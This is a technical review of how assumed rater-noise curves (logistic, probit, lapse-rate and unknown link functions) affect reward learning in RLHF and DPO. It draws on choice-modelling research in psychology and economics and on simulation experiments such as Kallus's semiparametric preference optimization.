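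Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in language models trained with DPO. They wrote synthetic datasets about preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. In one setup, the dog beat the bird in 99% of the examples comparing them, and no example compared the dog with the cat. They varied the share of examples favoring the bird over the cat from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's preference in the missing comparison jumped from near 0 to near 1 over a comparatively small change in that share. When the dog beat the bird in 50% of examples instead, the shift was gradual. Some jumps fell outside the regions the theory predicts, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to optimization difficulties.

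They see a trade-off between representing very strong preferences faithfully and making stable predictions about unseen ones. They think fragility may be acceptable in a model that only suppresses unsafe behavior in a narrow domain, but less so in a general-purpose model.

### How much one vote reveals

Fisher information measures how much information one vote gives about the gap g, and it equals F′(g)² / (F(g)(1 − F(g))). With n votes on a pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n × information). For the logistic curve, the information is p(1 − p), where p is the agreement rate.

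| | Logistic | Normal (probit) | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information per vote at 50% agreement | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.336 |
| Information per vote at 99% agreement | 0.0099 | 0.0270 | 0.0000083 |
| Standard error at 99%, after 1,000 votes | 0.32 | 0.19 | 11 |

A vote at 99% agreement gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as a vote at 50% under the logistic model, and about a ninth as much under the probit model. To get the standard error down to 0.1 under the logistic model, a developer needs 400 votes at 50% agreement but about 10,100 at 99%. Under the probit model, the developer needs about 3,700 votes at 99%.

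Both models use the same votes, so the probit model's narrower error bar doesn't reflect better evidence. It also doesn't account for the possibility that the assumed curve is wrong. After 1,000 votes with 99% agreement, the two models' estimates are 4.60 and 3.79, and the difference of 0.81 is more than twice the larger standard error.

In the chained example, the error bars are even more misleading. With 1,000 votes on each of the two pairs, the logistic model's 95% interval for the probability of an upset between A and C runs from about 1 in 4,100 to 1 in 24,000. The probit model's estimate is 1 in 610,000, far outside that interval.

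For large gaps, the logistic information falls roughly as e^(−gap), so the number of votes needed grows exponentially with the gap. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) reports that earlier theoretical bounds on the amount of data RLHF needs also grow exponentially with the range of rewards, which makes them useless when one response almost always beats another. The paper presents an algorithm that avoids this exponential dependence, which earlier researchers had conjectured was unavoidable.

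Intermediate responses can also greatly reduce the number of votes needed to measure a single gap. Measuring a gap of 9.21 directly from n votes gives a variance of about 10,000/n. If developers place three responses at equal distances between the two and split the votes evenly among the four smaller gaps, the variance is about 194/n, roughly fifty times smaller. This works only if the four gaps add up as the logistic curve implies, so the saving depends entirely on the assumption about noise.

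### Unanimous votes

If all n raters prefer A, the loss is −n log F(g). It keeps falling as g grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite under each of the three curves. The gap learned in practice depends on how training keeps it finite.

One influence is regularization, a penalty on large values, whose effect depends on the number of votes. The next table shows the fitted gap when training adds 0.05g² to the total loss for the pair.

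| Unanimous votes | Logistic gap | Normal (probit) gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 3.36 | 3.28 |
| 100 | 5.25 | 4.59 |
| 1,000 | 7.23 | 5.67 |

Under the logistic curve, a single vote produces a reward gap that corresponds to 84% agreement. More votes widen the gap at a rate that depends on the assumed noise curve.

Without a penalty, the learned reward gap depends on when training stops. In plain gradient descent on a single gap g with logistic loss, each step adds an amount proportional to 1 − σ(g), which is about e^(−g) once g is large. The gap therefore grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, and training ten times as long adds about 2.3. A reward model's parameters also affect many other pairs, and fitting those pairs can limit the gap or widen it.

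Unanimous votes set only a lower limit on the reward gap. After 20 unanimous votes, a true dissent rate of up to 14% is still plausible at the 95% level, so the gap under a logistic model could be anything above about 1.8. Comparisons involving rare behaviors often have only one vote, which is necessarily unanimous.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) object to DPO because the KL penalty stops working when the reward gap is infinite. The best policy then gives the losing response zero probability, however large the penalty weight λ is. This can happen even if raters are far from unanimous. If 80% of them would prefer A, three votes all go to A about half the time, and the fitted policy would then drop B completely.

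They argue that standard RLHF is less affected because in practice the reward model underfits such data. In the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues adjusted a penalty on the reward model's weights to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize, though developers can still stop training early.

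Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses and one vote per pair, where a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. DPO converged to producing only a at every value of λ they tried. They also report that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero, and they expect this to be more common in real data, since many responses appear only once or twice. (The dataset printed for that second test leaves the third response out of every comparison, so DPO would have no reason to change that response's score. The argument requires the response to have lost at least once.) A zero probability would be welcome for a dangerous answer, but DPO would also assign it to an acceptable answer that lost its only comparison.

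### IPO's finite target

As a remedy, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO). IPO keeps DPO's log-ratio difference Δ but replaces the logistic loss with

(Δ − 1/(2λ))²

The target for Δ is now finite. It is 5 at λ = 0.1, and increasing Δ beyond that raises the loss. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, likewise credit the squared form with keeping the policy close to the reference. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and unanimous votes for the first response, the best IPO policy picks that response with probability σ(1/(2λ)). This is 99.3% at λ = 0.1 and 62% at λ = 1, whereas under DPO it is 100% in both cases.

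Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues present IPO as a way to avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption. It still converts agreement rates into gaps, however. Suppose that a share p of many votes on one pair favors A. The average loss is p(Δ − 1/(2λ))² + (1 − p)(Δ + 1/(2λ))², and setting its derivative to zero gives

λΔ = p − ½

Since λΔ acts as the reward gap, IPO in effect uses a linear link function for this pair, F(g) = ½ + g, the uniform option in McFadden's survey. Agreement of 75% becomes a gap of 0.25, 99% becomes 0.49 and 99.99% becomes 0.4999.

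The straight line removes the divergence because it has no tails, but it also makes IPO nearly insensitive to differences between strong preferences. An answer that 1 rater in 100 accepts and one that 1 in 10,000 accepts receive almost the same penalty. If the second is much more dangerous, a developer who uses IPO has to convey that danger another way.

### Lapse rates

People sometimes click the wrong button or stop paying attention, even when one response is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues, whose raters compared clips of simulated robots and Atari games lasting one to two seconds, allowed for this. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because they expected human error not to vanish as the reward difference becomes extreme. The choice probability becomes

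P(1 preferred to 2) = 0.9 · σ(r₁ − r₂) + 0.05

The 10% is the lapse rate. Since half of the random answers are correct by luck, agreement can never exceed 95%.

This assumption greatly increases the gaps inferred from high agreement. If 94% of raters agree, the plain logistic model gives a gap of log(94/6), or 2.75. With the 10% lapse rate, σ(g) has to be 0.89/0.9, or 98.9%, which gives a gap of 4.49. The fitted gap becomes infinite once agreement reaches 95%, instead of only at 100%. The result is sensitive to the lapse rate, since a rate of 2% would give a gap of 2.92 at 94% agreement.

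A lapse rate also limits how much stray votes shrink large gaps. Under the logistic loss, one contrary label at a large gap adds a loss about equal to the gap, with no upper limit. With a 10% lapse rate, that loss never exceeds −log 0.05, or 3.00. At a gap of 10, the gradient from a contrary label is close to its maximum of 1 under the logistic model, but less than a thousandth of that under the lapse model. The lapse model in effect treats such a vote as a slip, which helps if the rater misclicked but also discards the objection of a rater who noticed a real danger that the others missed.

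Developers could check the lapse rate by including pairs where one response is gibberish. Agreement on those pairs should level off at 1 minus half that rate.

### How far a slightly wrong noise model can mislead

A noise model that predicts votes almost perfectly could still produce a very wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examine this possibility for rewards inferred from demonstrations. They measure the assumed human model's error by its KL divergence from people's actual behavior, and the reward's error by the squared distance between its learned and true parameters.

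Their first theorem gives a worst case for any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model. However small the allowed divergence from the model, some demonstrator stays within it and has the observed actions as its most likely ones, yet the squared reward error exceeds half its largest possible value. In the proof, the demonstrator strongly favors tiny intervals around the observed actions, but only if the reward has its true value. The intervals are too narrow to change the divergence much, but the likelihood depends only on behavior inside them. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator contrived. The construction also doesn't carry over to a single pairwise choice, which has only two options and therefore no narrow intervals.

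Their second theorem gives an upper limit. It assumes that a unique reward best explains the data, and that the log-likelihood is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature of at least c. Then

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence

The average is over the situations the demonstrator encounters. With unlimited data, the true reward fits the data worse than the learned one by at most the KL divergence. Since the curvature of the loss is at least c, a small difference in loss limits how far apart the two rewards can be.

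Concavity can fail in simple tasks, such as a grid Hong and colleagues describe where moving up is the best action if a reward parameter is low or high, but not in between. For pairwise comparisons with one free gap, however, the logistic model satisfies the concavity condition over any limited range of gaps, and c is the smallest value in that range of p(1 − p), the information per vote from earlier. The factor 2/c is 22 if no gap exceeds 2.20, 202 if none exceeds 4.60, and about 20,000 if gaps reach 9.21.

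The bound remains linear but becomes very loose near unanimity. Suppose raters have Gaussian noise and the true gap is 6.06, so they agree 99.99% of the time. Fitting a logistic model to unlimited votes gives a gap of 9.21, a squared error of 9.9. The divergence between the two models at the true gap is only 0.0019, and the theorem guarantees only that the squared error is at most 38. If the pair makes up one in 10,000 comparisons and its gap is a separate free parameter, its contributions to the average divergence and to the curvature both shrink by a factor of 10,000. The average divergence then looks negligible, but the error in the gap is as large as before.

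Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. In three grid tasks and in the game Lunar Lander, small errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the reward. The same held when they modeled the demonstrator on the play of ten people, and the reward estimate improved steadily as the assumed model came closer to the human one. But in each experiment they inferred only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, from plentiful data. The grid tasks used exact frequencies instead of samples, and the simulated Lunar Lander datasets had 10,000 observations each. A single vote on a dangerous answer constrains a reward model's estimate much less.

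## Evidence from choice studies in psychology and economics

Psychologists and economists fitted these models to human choices for decades before anyone used them to train a language model. They asked whether people's choices reveal the shape of the noise curve, and whether we can tell someone with different tastes from someone who just chooses more randomly. Both questions bear directly on learned rewards.

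### Telling one curve from another

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, studied all models in which each option has a fixed value plus independent noise from one common distribution. In these models, the chaining rule from the previous section gives the choice rate for A against C from the rates for A against B and B against C. Yellott proved that two such models allow exactly the same sets of pairwise rates only if their noise differences have the same distribution, up to a change of unit. Exact rates for enough pairs would therefore always distinguish a logistic curve from a normal one.

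The models are hard to tell apart because their predictions differ so little. In the table, A beats B and B beats C at the same known rate, and each model predicts how often A beats C. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, comes from a model that the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969. In this model, each option has a threshold, and a fluctuating level of excitation triggers a choice when it passes one.

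| Noise difference | A beats C, if both known rates are 75% | C beats A, if both known rates are 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace (Dawkins) | 87.5% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Logistic | 90.0% | 1 in 9,800 |
| Normal | 91.1% | 1 in 610,000 |

Yellott notes that all three models fit Dawkins's large set of published pair-comparison data very well. If each of the three pairs gets the same number of votes, it takes about 5,500 votes per pair for the difference between 90.0% and 91.1% to reach two standard errors.

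E. A. Chambers and David Cox studied how to choose between the logit (logistic) and probit models in *Discrimination between Alternative Binary Response Models* (1967). Neither model is a special case of the other, so the usual tests don't apply. Chambers and Cox took the logit as the null hypothesis and looked for the test most likely to reject it if the probit were true, then swapped the roles (Giles, *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*, 2016). In their simulations, the tests needed relatively large samples to have much chance of telling the models apart.

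Giles also describes a 2010 study by Chen and Tsurumi, who tried five criteria for picking the better model. They found that at least 1,000 observations were necessary. Two of the criteria worked when one outcome was much rarer than the other, but none worked well when the two were about equally common. Preference datasets that present responses in random order fall into the second case, since the first response wins about half the time.

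The shape of the choice curve can be hard to determine even when a task has an objectively correct answer. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* reports on one person who was repeatedly asked to choose the redder of two boxes on a screen. Choice rates rose with the difference in redness, roughly following a logistic curve. But the researchers didn't try a normal curve, and the 7,000 choices in the main experiment might well have been too few to distinguish the two. The person also chose one position about 60% of the time, although the redder box appeared equally often in each.

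Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, showed that the familiar curves belong to one family. In his model, two players score points at random, each at their own average rate, and the first to reach r points wins. If r is 1, the winning probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model, and as r grows they approach Thurstone's. Extending the formula to fractional r gives Dawkins's model as r approaches zero. Hamilton and colleagues based their remark about the similarity of the fitted models on Stern's later paper, *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992), where "linear" means that the choice probability depends only on the difference in value.

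This similarity holds for the votes people usually cast, but not in the tails. A standard normal curve stretched by a factor of 1.70 stays within one percentage point of the logistic curve at every gap. One percentage point hardly matters at 80% agreement, but it is large relative to a dissent rate that is itself a fraction of a percent. At a gap of 6, the worse response gets about 1 vote in 404 under the logistic curve and about 1 in 4,800 under the stretched normal curve. These rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points, so a few hundred votes at that gap would barely affect how well either model fits.

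The 60-fold difference between the logistic and normal predictions in the table's last column is also hard to detect. Even if we knew both 99% rates exactly, we would need about 29,000 votes on A against C without a single upset to reject the logistic model at the 5% level. If both curves fit the validation data equally well, a developer therefore has almost no evidence about which one to trust for a response that nearly everyone rejects.

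### The noise behind the curve

Pairwise votes provide even less information about the noise on each individual response. Gumbel noise produces the logistic curve, but Yellott pointed out that other distributions do too. The formula for one example, from 1964, fills a page, and Yellott remarked that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it. The normal curve is an exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that the difference between two independent errors can be normal only if each error is normal. Thurstone had apparently assumed this in 1927.

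If choices among three options satisfy Luce's axiom, as the logistic model predicts, the noise must be Gumbel. Yellott conjectured that choices among three options would always reveal the type of noise, but later found a counterexample. All these results require independent errors. If a passing mood raises or lowers a rater's utility for every response equally, it never changes a choice, so we can add any amount of such shared noise to a model without affecting its predictions.

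The type of noise starts to matter when raters choose from longer lists. Yellott imagines someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then from k identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models with independent noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. With independent Gaussian noise on every serving, the most valued drink would be chosen more often as k increased. Two developers who agree on the curve for pairs could therefore still disagree about what a rater's pick from a long list of similar responses implies.

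Some patterns of votes rule out all of these curves. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, any model with a single rising link function requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Fang and colleagues call this property strong stochastic transitivity and refer to recent statistical tests for it. The earlier example with noise that depends on the pair violates it, because A beat C less often than B beat C. Circular preferences also violate it, so a failed test shows that the model is wrong but not whether the problem is in the noise or the reward.

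### Groups with the same tastes and different noise

Economists and marketing researchers often describe each option by a few attributes, such as price and travel time, and estimate how much weight people give to each. If b is a person's true weights and s is the noise scale, choices identify only b/s, as with rewards. Two groups with identical tastes will therefore produce different estimated weights if one of them chooses more randomly. A marketing team that compares these estimates directly could conclude that one group cares less about price when it cares just as much but answered the survey less carefully.

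Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere made this point in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (1993) and proposed a test. If the tastes are the same, every coefficient in group 2 should equal the matching coefficient in group 1 multiplied by the same number, s₁/s₂. The researcher first fits each group separately, then fits a second model in which the two groups have the same coefficients, except that one group's are all multiplied by a free factor, the relative scale. If this model fits much worse than the separate ones, the groups have different tastes. If it doesn't, the researcher can test whether the factor is 1, which would mean the noise is equal too.

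Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, apply such a test to the choices of 52 members of fishing organizations in Chile, who picked the most and least important reasons not to monitor the marine areas they manage. The test rejected equal coefficients (p = 0.0009) but not proportional ones (p = 0.27), with about 2.7 times as much noise in the "least important" choices. However, one reason had a clearly positive coefficient in the "most important" choices (0.69) and a slightly negative one in the "least important" choices (−0.16). With so few respondents, the test could easily have missed a real difference in how people answered the two questions.

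Davis and colleagues simulated two groups of 5,000 people who chose among options with four attributes. The first group cared about all four, while the second ignored two of them and chose more erratically. The test found no evidence of different tastes (p = 0.9995) and wrongly attributed the whole difference to noise, which it estimated to be about three times as high in the second group.

In another example, they took a survey about protecting shorebirds and separated out 68 people who seemed to answer at random. The test didn't reject the hypothesis that these people had the same preferences as the other 250 (p = 0.08), because it multiplied the others' weights by a number close to zero, which would turn any preferences into random choices. The noisier a group is, the more easily it can be mistaken for a careless version of another group, and a developer who pools the two groups' votes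 because of such a test may be discarding a real disagreement.

Adonis Yatchew and Zvi Griliches showed in *Specification Error in Probit Models* (1985) that ignoring unequal noise in a probit model generally makes the estimates converge to the wrong values, even with unlimited data. In an ordinary linear regression, unequal noise makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them.

Suppose that raters value a unit of accuracy and a unit of politeness equally, at 1 each, but accuracy is harder to check. The difference in noise between two responses has a standard deviation of 2 when they differ by one unit of accuracy, and 1 when they differ by one unit of politeness. The better response then wins 69% of the votes in the first case and 84% in the second. A probit model that assumes a standard deviation of 1 in both cases matches these rates exactly with a weight of 0.5 on accuracy and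 1 on politeness.

The probit weights make raters seem to value politeness twice as much as accuracy. This ratio is wrong, and more votes would only narrow the error bars around it. If the raters had instead reported the difference in value as a number, with the same noise, a linear regression would have recovered both weights correctly. A policy trained on the probit weights would give up more accuracy for each gain in politeness than the raters would accept.

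### Ten datasets in favor of random scale

The Swait-Louviere test compares groups that the researcher has chosen in advance. In the 2000s, Louviere and others argued that noise also varies widely between individuals, and that economists had mistaken much of this variation for differences in taste. The standard "mixed logit" model gives each person their own weights, usually drawn from a normal distribution, but assigns everyone the same noise scale.

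Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, built a model that allows for both. Let b̄ be the average weights, dₙ the amount by which person n's tastes differ from them, and aₙ = 1/sₙ a positive random number that is larger for more consistent people. The person's coefficients are

θₙ = aₙ·b̄ + [γ + (1 − γ)·aₙ]·dₙ

where γ, between 0 and 1, controls how far aₙ also stretches the individual part. Setting aₙ to 1 for everyone gives the mixed logit, with differences in taste only. Setting dₙ to 0 gives a model in which people differ only in how randomly they choose.

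They fitted these models to ten surveys in which people made hypothetical choices about medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza deliveries, holidays and charge cards. On two standard criteria that reward fit and penalize extra parameters, the best model in all ten datasets had random scale. It was the full model in seven datasets and the scale-only model in three. On a third criterion with a lighter penalty, the mixed logit did slightly better in the two charge-card surveys. Random scale helped to describe people whom the mixed logit described poorly, namely those who decided almost entirely on one attribute and those who seemed to choose nearly at random.

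Fiebig and colleagues also found that differences between people, taken together, mattered about twice as much in the medical surveys as in the product surveys. Random scale accounted for more of the improvement in fit for medical tests and phones than for pizza, holidays and charge cards. They suggest that complicated choices may produce more variation in noise, though they call this preliminary. If they are right, we would expect noise to vary more when raters compare long technical answers.

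### Hess and Rose's reply

Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge that differences in noise between people with the same tastes have the same effect on choices as scaling all of each person's weights up or down in proportion. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, think this undermines the whole approach, because if both tastes and noise vary at random between people, researchers can't tell from choices how much of the variation comes from each. They don't deny that some people choose more randomly than others.

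They make the argument with lognormal distributions, which keep every weight on one side of zero. Suppose travelers choose between routes that differ in time and cost, and let θ = b/s for each attribute. Taking logarithms gives log θ = log b − log s. If noise is independent of taste and log s has variance v, then

Var(log θ_time) = Var(log b_time) + v

Var(log θ_cost) = Var(log b_cost) + v

Cov(log θ_time, log θ_cost) = Cov(log b_time, log b_cost) + v

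We can learn the three quantities on the left from the choices, but the right-hand sides contain four unknowns. Raising v and lowering all three taste terms by the same amount leaves the left-hand sides unchanged, so a range of values of v fits the choices equally well.

Hess and Rose demonstrate this on a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes. The log-likelihood in the table is the log of the probability that the fitted model assigns to all the observed choices, so a value closer to zero means a better fit. The last two columns show how the variance of log θ_time is divided between taste and noise.

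| Model with lognormal weights | Log-likelihood | Variance due to taste | Variance due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated tastes, equal noise | −9,326.70 | 3.56 | 0 |
| Uncorrelated tastes, varying noise | −9,326.45 | 0.17 | 3.44 |
| Correlated tastes, varying noise | −9,323.86 | 3.61 | 0.01 |

Noise accounts for 95% of the variation in the second model and less than 1% in the third. Hess and Rose regard all three models as formally equivalent and attribute the small differences in fit to simulation error.

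Hess and Rose argue that random scale improved the fit in Fiebig and colleagues' surveys because the weights were assumed to be normal. Multiplying normal weights by a lognormal scale produces a skewed distribution with long tails, and real coefficients may simply have that shape. In the Danish data, adding random scale to correlated normal weights raised the log-likelihood by 307, from −9,654 to −9,347, but correlated lognormal weights with no random scale did better still, at −9,327. The gain from random scale is therefore not, by itself, strong evidence that noise varies. The model with normal weights was also implausible, since it implied that a substantial share of travelers preferred slower or more expensive trips.

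This seems to establish that a better fit from adding random scale is evidence of varying noise only if the model without it had an equally flexible distribution of tastes. Fiebig and colleagues weren't necessarily wrong about people, and some of the variation they found may well be noise.

Researchers can still infer relative taste from the choices, because s cancels in the ratio θ_time/θ_cost, leaving b_time/b_cost. If travelers differed only in noise, this ratio would be the same for everyone and the two log coefficients would be perfectly correlated. In the first lognormal model their correlation is about 0.75, so under that model the Danish travelers must also differ in how they trade time against money.

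Forcing all the variation into the noise can distort even this ratio. In a plain logit model with the same tastes and noise for everyone, the estimated value of an hour of travel time is 37.91 Danish kroner. When Hess and Rose kept tastes the same but let the noise vary, the model fit far better (the log-likelihood improved by 1,121), and the estimate fell by more than three quarters, to 8.65 kroner.

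### Measuring the noise some other way

Hess and Rose allow exceptions when something other than the choices carries information about noise. A researcher can let the scale depend on a measured characteristic z, such as a respondent's age or the complexity of the question, for instance by setting s = exp(c·z). If z affects noise but not tastes, and all the coefficients shrink by the same proportion as z increases, then noise is rising with z. This inference fails if z is also related to tastes. For example, hurried raters may make more mistakes, but they may also be people who care less about accuracy, in which case the estimated c reflects differences in both noise and tastes.

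Another exception is a separate measurement that depends on the same noise scale. Hess and Amanda Stathopoulos tried this in 2011 by linking the consistency of people's choices to their engagement with the survey. Hess and Rose also mention models in which value isn't a simple weighted sum of the parameters, though they say researchers rarely use them. They warn that even with these approaches, the scale term may capture something other than noise.

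The three lognormal models of the Danish travelers predict essentially the same choices, but they differ in whether they attribute a person's large coefficients to stronger preferences or to more consistent choices. This matters to a developer because a policy that maximizes total value should give more weight to stronger preferences but no extra weight to consistency. Since the models' predictions are so similar, the developer can't determine which policy is right by validating on held-out choices, however many there are.

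None of these researchers optimized anything against the values they estimated. Economists use such models to forecast market shares or to price an hour of travel, usually for options much like those in the survey. Training a language model pushes it toward the responses the reward model scores highest, including kinds that no rater compared. We need experiments with a known true reward to test whether a wrong noise curve lowers that reward during such training.

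## Experiments with a known reward and a wrong noise curve

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true reward and the noise, generates votes from them, and gives only the votes to the training method. The researcher then scores the trained policy with the true reward. If two runs differ only in the assumed noise curve, the curve must have caused any difference in their scores, so comparing a run that assumes the correct curve with one that doesn't measures how much the wrong assumption changes the true reward. A simulation can't show whether real raters err in the way the researcher chose.

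### Why the curve can stay unknown

In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) shows that developers don't need to assume a noise curve if they decide in advance how far the policy may move. He replaces the KL penalty with a KL budget and seeks the highest average reward among policies whose average divergence from the reference policy is at most κ.

The best policy has the same form as with a KL penalty, except that λ is now whatever value exactly uses up the budget. As in DPO, the reward gap between two responses is then λΔ, where Δ is the log-ratio of response 1 minus that of response 2. The probability that response 1 wins is

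F(λΔ/s) = G(Δ)

Because F is unknown, it can absorb λ and s, leaving one unknown rising curve, G. Statisticians call this a single-index model because the prompt and responses affect the vote only through one number, Δ.

An error in the learned reward's overall scale doesn't change the final policy, because the developer shrinks the log-ratios to meet the budget. If training doubles every Δ by mistake, the developer has to shrink the log-ratios further.

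The shape is harder to determine, because an unknown G could cancel out a distortion of Δ. For example, if we cube every Δ and have G take the cube root first, all the probabilities stay the same. But among any three responses to a prompt, the two smaller reward gaps must sum to the largest. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, cubing turns the gaps of 1, 1 and 2 into 1, 1 and 8, which no three rewards can produce. The only distortion that preserves all such sums is multiplication by a constant. Kallus proves that the votes therefore determine the best policy within the budget, if each prompt has at least three possible responses and the comparisons are varied enough.

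The proof requires that the policy network can represent the best policy and that one curve G applies to every comparison, which rules out heteroscedastic noise. If we assume only that the better response wins a majority of votes in every pair, and let the noise vary freely, then any reward that orders every pair correctly fits the votes. Kallus doubts that the sizes of the reward gaps between responses can then be recovered unless the reward is very simple.

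### Three ways to learn the policy

Kallus offers three training methods. The first, PSPO, computes Δ for every comparison under a candidate policy, sorts the comparisons by Δ, and finds the non-decreasing curve that makes the votes most probable. Suppose five comparisons in order of Δ have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means that response 1 won. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the algorithm averages them and predicts 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The policy's score is the likelihood of the votes under the fitted curve. In practice, the method alternates between refitting the curve and taking a few training steps on the policy. The fitted curve is a staircase, so the score changes unevenly as the policy changes, which makes training difficult.

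OSPO estimates the curve by regression instead. It predicts each vote with a weighted average of the other votes, giving the most weight to comparisons with a similar Δ. It then adjusts the policy to make the actual votes more probable. Small errors in the estimated curve do little harm, because their effect on the policy grows roughly with their square. However, the regression works just as well if every Δ has the wrong sign, and a policy trained that way would favor the worst responses. The developer therefore checks after training whether Δ rises or falls with the votes, and flips the sign if necessary.

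RSPO takes one comparison that response 1 won and one that it lost, and checks whether the first has the larger reward gap Δ. The best policy is the one that passes this check most often. RSPO doesn't need to assume a noise curve, because every rising curve implies the same order. Comparing across pairs shows which gaps are larger as well as their signs, while checking only whether each winner has the higher reward would show just the signs.

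Counting correct checks gives no gradient to train on, so Kallus uses a smooth substitute. With Δ now measured as preferred minus rejected, the loss for comparisons i and j is

log(1 + e^(−(Δᵢ + Δⱼ)))

This is the DPO loss with β = 1, applied to the sum of two comparisons. It reintroduces the logistic curve, and the theorem for exact ranking doesn't cover it. Even exact ranking has weaker guarantees than OSPO. In one example with flexible policies, the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, ignoring logarithms. Halving the bound would take 16 times as much data for OSPO and about 4,000 times as much for RSPO. Kallus proves that PSPO converges to the right policy but gives no rate.

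### A test with 1,000 synthetic comparisons

In Kallus's first experiment, each prompt is a list of 20 random Gaussian numbers, and there are 10 possible responses. The reference policy picks one uniformly at random. A randomly chosen neural network defines the true reward. Each of the 1,000 runs has 1,000 comparisons.

If the true reward gap is g, response 1 wins with probability

½σ(4(g − d)) + ½σ(4(g + d))

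The votes behave as if a coin flip before each one gave one of the two responses a bonus of d. With d = 0, the curve is logistic with a noise scale of ¼. Kallus raises d from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25. The table shows how d affects the votes and which gap a logistic model with s = 1 would infer from them.

| True gap | Agreement at d = 0 | Agreement at d = 1.5 | Logistic gap inferred at d = 1.5 |
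|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 50.9% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 56.0% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 94.0% | 2.76 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 99.9% | 6.69 |

At d = 1.5, doubling the true gap from 1 to 2 makes the logistic model's inferred gap 11.5 times as large. Rescaling can't correct this because it doesn't change the ratio between the inferred gaps.

A small example shows how the distortion reduces true reward. Suppose two prompts are equally common, each has two responses that the reference policy produces equally often, and the true reward gaps are 1 and 2. With an average KL budget of 0.2, the best policy gives the better response 72% of the time on the first prompt and 87% on the second. A policy based on the logistic gaps of 0.24 and 2.76 uses nearly the whole budget on the second prompt and gives the better response 55% and 91% of the time. Even with unlimited votes, its gain in true reward over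 the reference policy is 8% smaller than the best policy's.

Kallus compared the three methods with DPO at the same budget of 0.2. All four did well at d = 0. As d grew, DPO's true reward fell. RSPO handled small shifts better, but its reward also fell at larger ones, which Kallus attributes to its logistic loss. OSPO did best at every value of d, and PSPO did less well but stayed roughly level. Even with a learned curve, performance dropped slightly at large shifts, because votes on small gaps were then nearly random.

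Since Kallus rescaled every policy to the same budget, the difference between DPO and OSPO must come from the curve's shape, not its scale. This confirms that a wrong curve can lower the true reward. The shift is severe, though. At d = 1.5, a reward gap that would win 98% of votes under the logistic curve wins only 56%. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), which proposes another method for unknown link functions, also warns that the loss from wrongly assuming Bradley-Terry "could be non-negligible".

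### A test with a small language model

The second experiment uses Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, lightly fine-tuned on 2,000 responses from the public dataset UltraFeedback. A public reward model from the Skywork project serves as the true reward. For each of 5,000 prompts, the language model writes two responses and the reward model scores them. Kallus rescales the score differences to a standard deviation of 1 and draws votes from the same kind of shifted curve, with a noise scale of 1 instead of ¼.

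At a KL budget of 0.5, the methods performed similarly when the noise was logistic. As the shift grew, DPO's performance fell more than that of the other three. But OSPO and PSPO were unstable, and RSPO was the steadiest of the three, although it had been sensitive to large shifts in the synthetic test. To keep training from stalling where the learned curve was flat, Kallus mixed 5% of a logistic curve into both PSPO and OSPO, so both still relied partly on the usual assumption of logistic noise.

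Kallus advises reading these results only qualitatively. Each of the four repetitions used 64 evaluation prompts drawn from the training prompts. Training lasted 25 updates of 16 comparisons each, or 400 in total.

The wider noise also reduces the error from assuming logistic noise for the same shift. At d = 1.5, doubling the true gap from 1 to 2 multiplies the inferred gap by 2.2, compared with 11.5 under the narrower noise. The logistic model's error is then mostly in scale, which the budget corrects. This makes it less clear than in the synthetic test that the shape of the curve caused DPO's decline. Differences in how well each method trains could also have contributed.

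### Learning the curve from wins and losses

In *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, Yamasaki (2026) tests a similar idea on players with numerical ratings. The method first fits ratings with the logistic curve. It then holds the ratings fixed and fits a rising curve to the results, much as PSPO does, and can repeat both steps.

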